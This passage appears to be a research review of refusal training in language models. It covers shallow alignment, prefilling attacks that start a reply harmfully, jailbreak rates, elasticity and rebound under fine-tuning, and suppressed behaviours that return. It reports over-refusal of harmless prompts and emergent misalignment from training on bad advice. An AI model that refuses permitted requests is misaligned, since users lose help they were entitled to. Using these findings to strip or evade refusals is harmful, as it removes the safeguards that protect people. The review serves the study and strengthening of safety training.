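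Refusals can also be narrow in how far into a reply they reach. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose a model will answer a question about Australia's capital in two steps, by opening with "The" and then completing the sentence with "capital is Canberra". With the numbers invented, the probability before any refusal training is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

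Refusal training could lower the probability that the model gives the answer to 0.0009 in two ways. It could cut the probability that the reply opens with "The" to 0.001 and leave the probability of completing the answer after that opening at 0.9, or it could cut both to 0.03. A user who asks the question sees almost the same behaviour either way. But if anything causes the reply to open with "The", the first model completes the answer 90% of the time and the second only 3%.

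Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models resemble the first case, which they called shallow safety alignment. They compared the probabilities that the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave to each next token in harmful answers. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

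The base version of Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When researchers started its replies with a short apology and "I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any additional training. Base models already learn in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so alignment only needs to supply the opening to make them look safe. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds a theory on this tendency to continue whatever the first tokens began. The tendency allows a shortcut in which training shifts the first tokens towards a refusal and the rest of the reply follows.

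Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse at the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. Qi and colleagues point out that neither procedure measures how far into a reply the model can still refuse.

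A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm becomes easier to detect in the hidden states as a harmful reply gets longer, if researchers insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn and read the states there. The signal is much less clear in the states of the reply's own tokens. As with grammar, the model seems to lack a link between recognising harm and acting on it.

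### Where refusal sits and how training spreads it

If refusals are narrow because a few components produce them, a training method that involves more of the network might make models refuse in more situations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They tested each model on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

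| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that worked (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 32.0 |

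The training method affects how many situations refusals cover. ORPO made all three models more resistant to jailbreaks than the other methods did, and it led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than plain fine-tuning, so coverage can widen without more needless refusals. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from the data, since it required pairs of replies and so used a different set of prompts. It may also have reduced the models' knowledge. On 200 factual questions, the Llama model trained with ORPO scored 28.5%, compared with 35.5% after plain fine-tuning, and the Gemma models showed a similar drop.

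Activation patching gives less support to the idea that refusals cover more situations when they are spread across a network. In Gemma, all the tested components contributed fairly evenly to refusals after both plain fine-tuning and ORPO, yet jailbreaks worked 44.2% of the time on one model and 3.4% on the other. In Llama, plain fine-tuning left one attention head with a strong influence against refusing, reasoning shifted the main influence to an MLP near the end, and ORPO spread it over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence under every method. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method spread refusals evenly while also leaving the model's abilities undamaged and its behaviour correctable with a small edit. They tested only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and their rankings of the components in Gemma changed considerably when they resampled the prompts.

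Copying weights between models also helps locate where refusals are produced. When Zong and colleagues repeated their RealSafe experiment with 100 harmful prompts, copying the MLP weights again transferred far more refusals than copying the attention weights, 61 compared with 8. They then copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any block and came first in all six searches for the best combination across two pairs of models. But refusals were only partly localised, since those four layers alone transferred just 13 refusals out of 100.

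The full set of MLP weights again caused needless refusals, on 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The researchers had selected harmless prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so ordinary users would not see the same rate. Using more weights did not always help. On one set of 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, six of the seven blocks gave 24 correct refusals and 9 needless ones, while all seven gave 19 and 11. Layers 8 to 11 caused only one needless refusal in 100, which suggests that selecting the right layers could partly separate useful refusals from needless ones, though it would lose most of the useful ones.

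### What broader data and deeper training achieve

If uniform data make refusals narrow, more varied data should widen them. Klerings and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B into two models, one with safety examples written only as commands and the other with the same kind of examples in many grammatical forms. In the form where the first model did worst, it failed on 85% of harmful requests, counting failures as before, while the second failed on 8%. The second model's failure rate was 28 to 77 points lower in six of the eight forms and barely different in a seventh. General abilities stayed about the same.

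For plain commands, however, the share rose from 0% to 23%. The worst result across all forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%, a smaller improvement than the 8% alone would indicate. The average fell from about 41% to 12%. The researchers attribute the rise for commands to the varied set containing fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training data still consisted mostly of commands to obey. They think more data might reduce the effect. They kept safety examples to 1% of the mixture to limit needless refusals but did not report how many of these the varied examples caused.

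To address shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then break off into a refusal. With just 256 of these, mixed with harmless examples, attacks that supply a harmful opening succeeded 2.8 to 4.5% of the time, down from 42 to 57%. The model also better resisted attacks that search for text to add to a request and attacks that vary how the model samples its words. Its win rate against a reference model in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test is weak evidence about how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are where needless refusals usually appear. Deeper refusals also don't necessarily cover more situations. Klerings and colleagues tested this kind of deepened model and found that it was still sensitive to grammar.

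Later methods affect more of the reply without using such examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) splits preference training into stages and reports that this suppressed unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at token positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in an opening apology. The effect still peaks around the decision and fades afterwards, so much still depends on one point in the reply, even if that point is harder to reach.

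Better data may not remove the whole gap. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), students imitated safe and unsafe teachers in drone navigation and in office work done by a language model. The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour transferred less well to new tasks. A possible reason is that safe behaviour is more complicated, because it requires doing the task and also noticing when not to. If so, safe behaviour would lag behind ability even in a model trained on equal amounts of both.

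*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that safety training transferred better in a related setting, where a model could profit by exceeding its permissions. The training still reduced violations after the researchers changed the documents and tools, reworded the permission, or split one overall limit into a limit for each account. The model also used wider permissions when it was given them, so it had not just learned to hold back. The experiments tested permissions rather than dangerous knowledge, and the new situations kept the underlying rules of the old ones. The results are good evidence that safety training can carry over to new wording, but the experiments didn't test the larger change to a form of writing absent from the safety data.

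## Training refusals in and training them out

Even if a model has been taught to refuse in more situations, its refusals may take far fewer examples to undo than to teach, which would give anyone who can fine-tune the model a large advantage over its developer. Ji and colleagues argue that undoing them does take fewer examples, because alignment uses much less data than pretraining. They call this effect elasticity and divide it into two parts: resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment, and rebound, an aligned model's quick return towards that behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

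A model is elastic if, after a developer aligns it on one dataset, some simple procedure can bring it back close to where it started by training it on a much smaller dataset. The first step is called forward alignment and the second is called inverse alignment.

### Training as compression

The theory starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, because it can give likely tokens short codes. The ideal code for a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. The average code length over a dataset is the training loss in different units, so a model that learns to predict a dataset also learns to compress it.

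Ji and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that every token is a 0 or a 1. A dataset then forms a tree in which each path from the root spells out a text, and each branch is weighted by the share of the dataset that follows it. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree. Ji and colleagues assume that a larger model learns more layers.

When a model trains on several datasets together, their trees merge. The weight of each branch becomes an average of its weights in the separate trees, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the merged tree is almost identical to the pretraining tree. A model with limited capacity loses far more by misrepresenting the large dataset than the small one, so its fit to the small one should degrade first. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region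 that sends its resources to its one large city before its villages.

### The elasticity theorem

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, and D₃ a small later dataset that disturbs the model. Two ratios describe their sizes:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is far above 1

l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is far below 1

Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the model's compression rates on D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two datasets are comparable. The theorem states that

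dγ₂/dl = Θ( k × dγ₁/dl ), with both derivatives above zero

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, as the disturbance grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues liken this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the less stiff one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so size multiplied by change in fit should be the same for both datasets. Olmo 3 had roughly one safety token for every 53,000 pretraining tokens. If this relation held exactly, a shift of 0.5 in the model's fit to its safety data would accompany a shift of about 0.00001 in its fit to the pretraining data.

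The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that text frequencies in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory.

The direction of the effect is a more serious problem. They define the adjusted rate as

γ = log M − compression rate

where M is the number of endpoints in the tree. Good compression means a low compression rate and therefore a high γ, but the paper describes a low γ as good. Under the printed formula, the positive derivatives mean that the disturbance improves the model's fit to both datasets.

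The derivation for the larger dataset also contains an error. The result is the difference between two nearly equal terms, about 1/k and 1/(k+1), so it is only about 1/k². To get the first term, Ji and colleagues replace kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, which drops a correction of about the same size as the result. Restoring it makes the derivative for the larger dataset negative. In a simple case with k = 100, where each text is equally likely to have 0.5 or 1.5 times the average frequency in each dataset, the derivatives are about +0.0032 for the alignment data and −0.00003 for the pretraining data. They still differ in size by a factor of about k, but the model does slightly better on the alignment data, because unrelated text spreads its probability more evenly and so helps with replies that pretraining had made unlikely.

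The theorem therefore supports the claim that a model's fit to a small dataset is more sensitive, but not the claim that it gets worse. Its independence assumption excludes the most important case, in which the later data contain harmful answers to the same requests that the model learned to refuse during alignment. The theorem also describes a model that trains on all three datasets at once, whereas real training is sequential and the most recent data have far more influence than their volume suggests. If only volume mattered, the few safety examples in Olmo 3's training would hardly have changed its behaviour.

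### Forward and inverse alignment

The experiments can still be right where the theorem is wrong. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's replies to held-out prompts. For forward alignment, they trained the first checkpoint on replies from the second, and for inverse alignment, they trained the second on replies from the first. They compared the training losses, taking a lower loss to mean an easier task.

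| Model | Fine-tuning data | Forward loss | Inverse loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.2018 | 0.1589 | 0.0429 |
| Llama2-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.2069 | 0.1909 | 0.0160 |
| Llama2-7B | Safety | 0.2809 | 0.2730 | 0.0079 |
| Llama2-13B | Safety | 0.2439 | 0.2419 | 0.0020 |
| Llama3-8B | Safety | 0.2156 | 0.2097 | 0.0059 |

Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those with the third checkpoint. But the gap was smallest on safety data, which matters most for refusals. For Llama2-7B, the forward loss was 27% higher than the inverse loss on Alpaca but only 3% higher on safety data. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the safety gap of 0.0079 means the model gave the target tokens a typical probability of 75.5% in forward alignment and 76.1% in inverse alignment. Seven of the nine safety comparisons had gaps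 below 0.015. The other two, both for Llama3-8B, had gaps of about 0.04.

Training loss is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. The two directions use different target replies, and some replies are harder than others for any model to predict. The loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and a part due to imperfect imitation. Suppose the first checkpoint's replies have an unavoidable loss of 0.15 and the second's 0.19. A model that imitates either set with 0.01 of additional loss will score 0.16 in the inverse direction and 0.20 in the forward direction, though neither was harder to learn. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own replies would remove this effect, but the comparison would still be between two points partway through fine-tuning and would not measure how many examples or steps each direction needs.

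### Rebound

The rebound experiments come closer to what someone would do to remove a model's refusals. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, either unfavourable reviews or unsafe replies. The models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour.

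A higher starting point could explain the faster decline but not the lower end point. Another possible cause is practice with the format. A model trained on 10,000 dialogues has learned about such dialogues in general, so it may learn any new pattern in them more quickly, including an unsafe one. Training some models on neutral dialogues first would show how much of the effect comes from this practice.

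Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards, and a 72-billion-parameter version also rebounded. However, larger models would show the same pattern if they learned faster from any fine-tuning data, even without a particular tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

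Pretraining volume is a better test of the theory because it can vary while model size stays fixed. Ji and colleagues tested published TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens and found that rebound grew with the amount of pretraining, as they had predicted. They also found rebound when they used preference training for the reversal, and when they swapped the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

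If a model trained to produce negative text also rebounds when it is then trained on positive text, as in the last result, rebound can't be a weakness of alignment alone.

### Two forces in a training step

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) analyzes how a single training step changes the probability of an aligned reply. In the simplest case, the reply is one token, and only some tokens count as aligned, such as the start of an apology. Let a be the total probability the model assigns to aligned tokens, and u = 1 − a the probability it assigns to the others. Let A be the model's distribution within the aligned group, normalized to sum to 1, and U the same for the other group. Let p be the distribution of the training data.

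Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each token that is more common in the data than in the model's output, and lowers the score of each token that is less common. When the scores become probabilities again, the change in a is

change = η × a × u × [ (A − U)·p − a × ΣAᵢ² + u × ΣUᵢ² ]

where η is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state.

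The sums of squares measure how concentrated the probability is within each group. A sum is 1 if one token has all of the group's probability, and 0.1 if ten tokens share it equally.

Suppose a model gives aligned replies 90% of the time, and its non-aligned replies have a concentration of 0.1. If it has learned to refuse in nearly the same words every time, so that the aligned concentration is 0.8, the rebound term is

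−0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.71

If its refusals vary more and the concentration is 0.3, the term is

−0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.26

The model with uniform refusals therefore has a rebound force almost three times as strong. Both figures must still be multiplied by a × u, which is 0.09 here.

Unlike elasticity, this formula has no term for pretraining. If the groups are swapped, so that 90% of replies are non-aligned with a concentration of 0.8 and the aligned ones have a concentration of 0.1, the rebound term becomes +0.71 and the force pushes the model towards alignment. In this simple case, the rebound force works against whichever kind of reply is both common and concentrated.

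The rebound force doesn't make a model drift back on its own. The model moves only when the training data differ from what it would have written. If the data match its output exactly, the driving force in the first example is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1, or +0.71, which cancels the rebound. The multiplier a × u shrinks as a model approaches complete alignment. At 99% aligned, with the same concentrations of 0.8 and 0.1, the rebound term grows to −0.79 but the multiplier falls to 0.0099, so the first step of reversal is about an eighth as large as at 90%.

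The single-token case also assumes that training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others. The full theory replaces this assumption with a table of weights, called a kernel, that describes how training on one piece of text affects the model's predictions elsewhere. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative sizes of these weights stay about the same during fine-tuning, which is plausible for short runs on limited data but untested at industrial scale. They can't measure either force directly in a large model, so their experiments test only whether the results fit the theory's general pattern.

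### Misaligned models revert as well

Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe replies to harmful requests and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their starting safety rate, however long the first stage had lasted. In another experiment, they first trained models on bad advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they then trained the models on good advice, the misbehaviour dropped sharply within a few steps. They measured it with only 44 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop appeared across models.

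These results rule out the simplest version of the third asymmetry, in which good behaviour is hard to train in and easy to train out, while bad behaviour is easy to train in and hard to train out. They don't rule out elasticity, because a base model with a little instruction training mostly gives ordinary advice, so a model that stops giving bad advice is also returning to its earlier state. Both experiments, and Ji and colleagues' reversed experiment with film reviews, fit a rule that recent changes are easier to undo than to make.

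To separate the two theories, researchers need a case in which a model moves away from its pretrained state unusually fast. Huang and colleagues created one by adding a third stage of training. They trained models on safe replies, reversed the training until each model's safety rate reached its original value or came within half a percentage point of it, and then trained on safe replies again. Models that had trained longer in the first stage regained their safety faster in the third, even though all the models behaved about the same at the start of that stage. The same happened with film reviews and bad advice.

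A pull towards pretraining can't explain this on its own, since it would act equally on models whose behaviour had returned to the same point. The models must have kept something from the first stage. In Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safe replies was −1.376 before any safety training. It rose to −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full behavioural reversal, and to −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. These values correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 25%, 32% and 35%. Part of the first rise may come from the reversal stage itself, which used prompts from the same collection. Testing a model that had only the reversal training would show how much.

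Reversed refusals therefore fit the definition of suppressed knowledge, except that the model regains a behaviour, rather than a fact, with little training. More worryingly, the same applies to bad advice. A model that seems to have stopped giving bad advice after training on good advice may start again after only a few steps of training on bad advice.

### Uniform refusals reverse faster

According to the worked example, a model with uniform refusals should lose them faster. To test this, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful prompts with four sets of replies. The first used a single fixed sentence, the second drew on ten stock refusals, the third used full replies written by another model, and the fourth used those full replies rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates. When the researchers reversed the training,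 models trained on narrower data lost safety faster than the others when compared at the same safety rate.

The order held for reversal with harmful answers and with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Alpaca is the better test of the rebound force because it has little to do with safety and so should exert only a small driving force. It also couldn't have taught the models much harmful content, but the researchers scored replies only for safety, not for whether harmful answers were correct.

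The four sets also differ in content as well as variety. A full reply may explain why a request is harmful and offer an alternative, while a stock apology does neither. Comparing one fixed sentence with ten isolates variety better, since only the number of wordings changes. Comparing full replies with their rewritten versions also keeps the substance roughly constant.

### How many examples it takes

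Developers can train refusals into a model with relatively few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples to an instruction dataset, about 3% of the total, made a Llama model substantially safer without much loss of ability on standard tests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes a stronger result to the same study, that refusals making up about 5% of the data are often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

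*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports results for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compares training on replies that only state a refusal with training on replies that only give the reasons for refusing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, and the same percentage for harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Safety examples | Refusal statements: harmful | Refusal statements: harmless | Reasons: harmful | Reasons: harmless |
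|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 48 | 2 | 71 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 71 |

With 256 examples, the model already refused nearly every harmful request in this test. Adding more refusal statements could barely improve this, and it made the model refuse more harmless requests. At 2,048 examples, the model complied with only 16% of the harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues had seen the same problem and called it exaggerated safety. When the examples gave reasons, the model kept answering most harmless requests at every dataset size in the table.

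A developer can train a model to refuse with very little data, but teaching it when not to refuse is harder. It is less clear how much data is needed to make refusals robust. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used preference training to protect finished chat models against jailbreaks, in runs with up to 6,500 and up to 100,000 samples, though the models may have needed fewer. The side effects depended on the model as well as the data. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the safest model and also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 specially designed examples to block most attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. Robustness may therefore depend more on whether the examples resemble the attack than on how many there are.

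### Refusals that come from pretraining

A few hundred examples may be enough because models don't have to learn refusal from scratch. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three base models refused some harmful requests without any safety training. To find the neurons responsible, they froze each model's weights and trained an on-off switch for every MLP neuron. The training favoured selecting a small set of neurons that produced refusals, while the remaining neurons produced harmful answers. The selected neurons, which they call a refusal circuit, made up less than 1% of the MLP neurons in each model.

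The first column of figures below comes from one set of harmful requests and the other two from another. All are percentages.

| Base model | Requests refused | Harmful answers, intact model | Harmful answers, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0 | 48.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2 | 32.7 | 88.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6 | 42.1 | 88.1 |

Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. When the researchers switched off every MLP neuron outside the circuit, the model refused every harmful request in the first set.

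The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the test contained only harmful requests, so a network that refuses everything would also reach it. Choosing which neurons to keep is also a kind of training, and with enough neurons to choose from, the search might assemble a refusing network that the intact model never used. The same doubt applies to the removal results, since the search selected neurons whose removal would lead to harmful answers, and the random neurons were not selected this way.

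Repeated searches on one model found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons on average, though each could produce refusals on its own. Refusal in these models evidently has no single location. The circuit also changed gradually during Llama-3-8B's safety training, and after several checkpoints its overlap with the original had fallen to about 60%.

The best evidence that the circuits matter comes from training them. Yu and colleagues restricted safety fine-tuning to the circuit and compared it with fine-tuning an equal number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, harmful answers from Llama-3-8B fell from about 50% to 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with the random neurons. For Qwen, they fell from 34% to 11.3% and 19.8%, respectively. Training the circuit clearly worked better, but training a random 1% or so of the neurons was still enough to teach many refusals.

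On a different set of harmful requests, fine-tuning Llama's circuit lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 50.5%. Circuit fine-tuning had produced a large improvement on the earlier test, so its small effect here is a good reason not to assume that a trained-in refusal is robust.

Base-model refusals also complicate elasticity. If Llama-3-8B already refused almost half of the harmful requests in one test, a complete return to its pretrained behaviour would leave it still refusing that many. Any further drop in refusals would have to come from the harmful training examples rather than from elasticity. It is also unclear to what extent these refusals come from web text. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because its developer had released it with some safety alignment.

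### Counting both directions

A direct test of the third asymmetry would count how many examples it takes to raise one model's refusal rate from, say, 20% to 80%, and how many it then takes to bring the rate back to 20%. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments come closest, but their smallest set of positive examples was 1,000, while other studies produced refusals with a few hundred. Suppose 250 examples are enough to install a refusal, but a developer uses 10,000, and someone then removes it with 250. Comparing those totals would make training the refusal in look 40 times as hard as training it out, even though 250 examples were enough for each.

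The extra 9,750 examples would matter only if they made the refusal harder to undo. Huang and colleagues found that a longer first stage did not prevent a quick reversal, and Ji and colleagues found that more positive examples made the decline faster. More of the same data seems to add little protection, though more varied replies did slow the reversal.

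## What suppression leaves behind in small, fully known models

Further training can bring back a lost behaviour within a few steps, but in a large model it is hard to tell what had survived before that training. Some researchers therefore study networks small enough to train many times, using rules they wrote themselves. They know exactly what each network learned, and they can suppress one rule, leave the others alone, and train a control network without that rule.

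Results from these networks show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how often it occurs in large language models or how many training steps it takes there. A letter-counting skill may also behave differently from facts about chemistry.

### A wrapper over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to count how often a letter appears in a string. They then took networks that could count *a* and fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

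Fine-tuning can add a wrapper, which is a small change to the result of a skill the network already has. If f is the original skill and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)). In this example, f counts the *a*s in the input x, and g adds one to the count.

Networks rarely trained to count *b* during pretraining learned this shortcut. They counted *b* correctly only in strings with the planted pattern, and their accuracy at counting *a* collapsed. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the networks could count *a* again and got worse at *b*. The researchers chose those neurons to produce this effect, but choosing so few neurons to delete could hardly teach a network to count, so the skill must have been there already. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the hidden states.

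Retraining gave a less striking result. Networks that had practiced more on *b* during pretraining relearned the old task in 100 to 1,000 steps, but those that had learned the shortcut took about 3,000. A baseline pretrained to count *b* took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, so the shortcut networks needed about two-thirds as many. The true difference is probably larger, because the baseline reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates.

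The planted pattern also gave these networks a reason to keep their old skill, since the new answer depended on it, whereas a refusal doesn't depend on the answer it replaces. A second experiment had no such pattern. Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and finally trained them to write twists again. The control had learned from stories without twists. In the cleanest comparison, fine-tuning had reduced twists in two models to the control's level, 12% of stories. After 30 steps of retraining, these two models wrote twists in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

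Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the samples may have been as small as 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the baselines never reached.

The wrapper account describes what remains after a short period of fine-tuning. The counting networks were fine-tuned for only 10,000 steps, and a higher learning rate still damaged the old skill in some of them. This suggests that longer or stronger training could eventually remove the skill.

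### A grammar with deleted rules

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining in the main experiment. The training data came from an artificial grammar in which a starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, giving a string of 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols, and at each level every symbol has six alternative expansions that serve as synonyms. A network saw 128 million of the grammar's roughly 11 trillion possible strings in pretraining, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorise the strings.

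The researchers then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and trained the network only on strings that used the other three. They added no rules and no penalty for using the deleted expansions. This is like taking a model that uses both "sofa" and "couch" and training it further on text in which only "sofa" appears. The model would soon stop writing "couch", but it might retain the word's meaning for much longer.

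Luo and colleagues measured the network's writing and understanding separately. To measure writing, they let the network generate strings and counted how many expansions used a deleted rule. To measure understanding, they took a string that followed the remaining rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym, and compared the network's hidden states just before the last token. Their similarity is close to 1 if the network still treats the two versions as synonyms, and falls towards the value for two different symbols if the deleted rule has lost its meaning. A linear probe, fitted only on the remaining rules and tested on deleted ones, gave similar results.

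The share of deleted rules in the network's output started at one half and soon fell to almost zero at every level. The similarity stayed close to 1 until orders of magnitude more training had passed. During that extra training, the network could still predict the next allowed token almost as well as possible when given a string that contained deleted rules. But starting a string with deleted rules did not make it produce more of them, so such a prompt could not have brought the old behaviour back.

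The network's knowledge of the deleted rules lasted long after the behaviour had stopped, but eventually it disappeared altogether. The similarity dropped, and at about the same time the network's predictions after deleted rules got worse.

### Steady pushes and random steps

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by two kinds of movement in the weights. The training algorithm they used makes every update about the same size, which the learning rate η sets. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves η after one step and 100η after 100 steps. If the updates point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the weight has typically moved only 10η. The number of steps t needed to cover a given distance is therefore

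steady push: t = distance / η

random steps: t = (distance / η)²

Fine-tuning on data that lack the deleted rules steadily trains the model not to write them, but does not train it either to lose or to keep its understanding of them. That understanding should therefore wear away only through random variation in the updates, caused by which examples happen to be in each batch.

Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps needed for suppression and quadruple the number needed to lose the representation. The researchers tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves for writing lined up when they scaled time by the learning rate, and the curves for understanding lined up when they scaled it by the square of the rate. A tenfold cut in the learning rate thus made suppression ten times slower and representational loss a hundred times slower. According to Jain and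 colleagues, developers often fine-tune at a tenth to a thousandth of the pretraining rate, which by this rule would greatly extend the period in which a model holds knowledge it doesn't express.

Luo and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that continued pressure against the deleted rules slowly destroys them. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token already about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. This stopped the pressure once the rules were well suppressed, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

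Two common ways of restraining the weights changed how long the network kept the deleted rules, but not how long suppression took. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, it takes about 1/(η × λ) steps to have a large effect, or 100,000 steps at η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. When this was shorter than the time random drift needed to erase the deleted rules, the network lost them sooner. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the loss. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, even though the network still didn't write the deleted rules. A developer who fine-tunes this way to protect a model's general abilities may therefore also protect the knowledge that the fine-tuning was meant to suppress.

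Waiting for drift is a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge because drift should wear away anything the fine-tuning data don't exercise, including knowledge the developer wants to keep.

### How quickly the rules came back

The researchers also took networks from many points in fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar until the deleted rules made up 45% of expansions, close to the original half. Networks taken after suppression but before the representations decayed relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a blank network learned them. This advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued. Networks taken from the last point were faster than a blank network only at the top level and slower at the other three.

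At the lowest level, relearning was slower than learning from scratch at every starting point, even where the probe could still decode the deleted rules well. An untrained network learns these simple rules in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one must first undo the low probabilities it has learned. Relearning time alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the suppressed rules had been removed. These relearning times come from a single run, and a network pretrained only on the remaining rules would be a better control than an untrained one.

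In a test with natural language, Luo and colleagues used a model that had learned only English as a control. They trained another model, with 34 million parameters, on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It almost stopped producing French well before step 100. At about step 100, the difference between real and shuffled French sentences began to fade from its hidden states. When the researchers resumed bilingual training at step 100, the model recovered its French almost at once, but when they waited until step 1,000 or later, it took nearly as long as the control.

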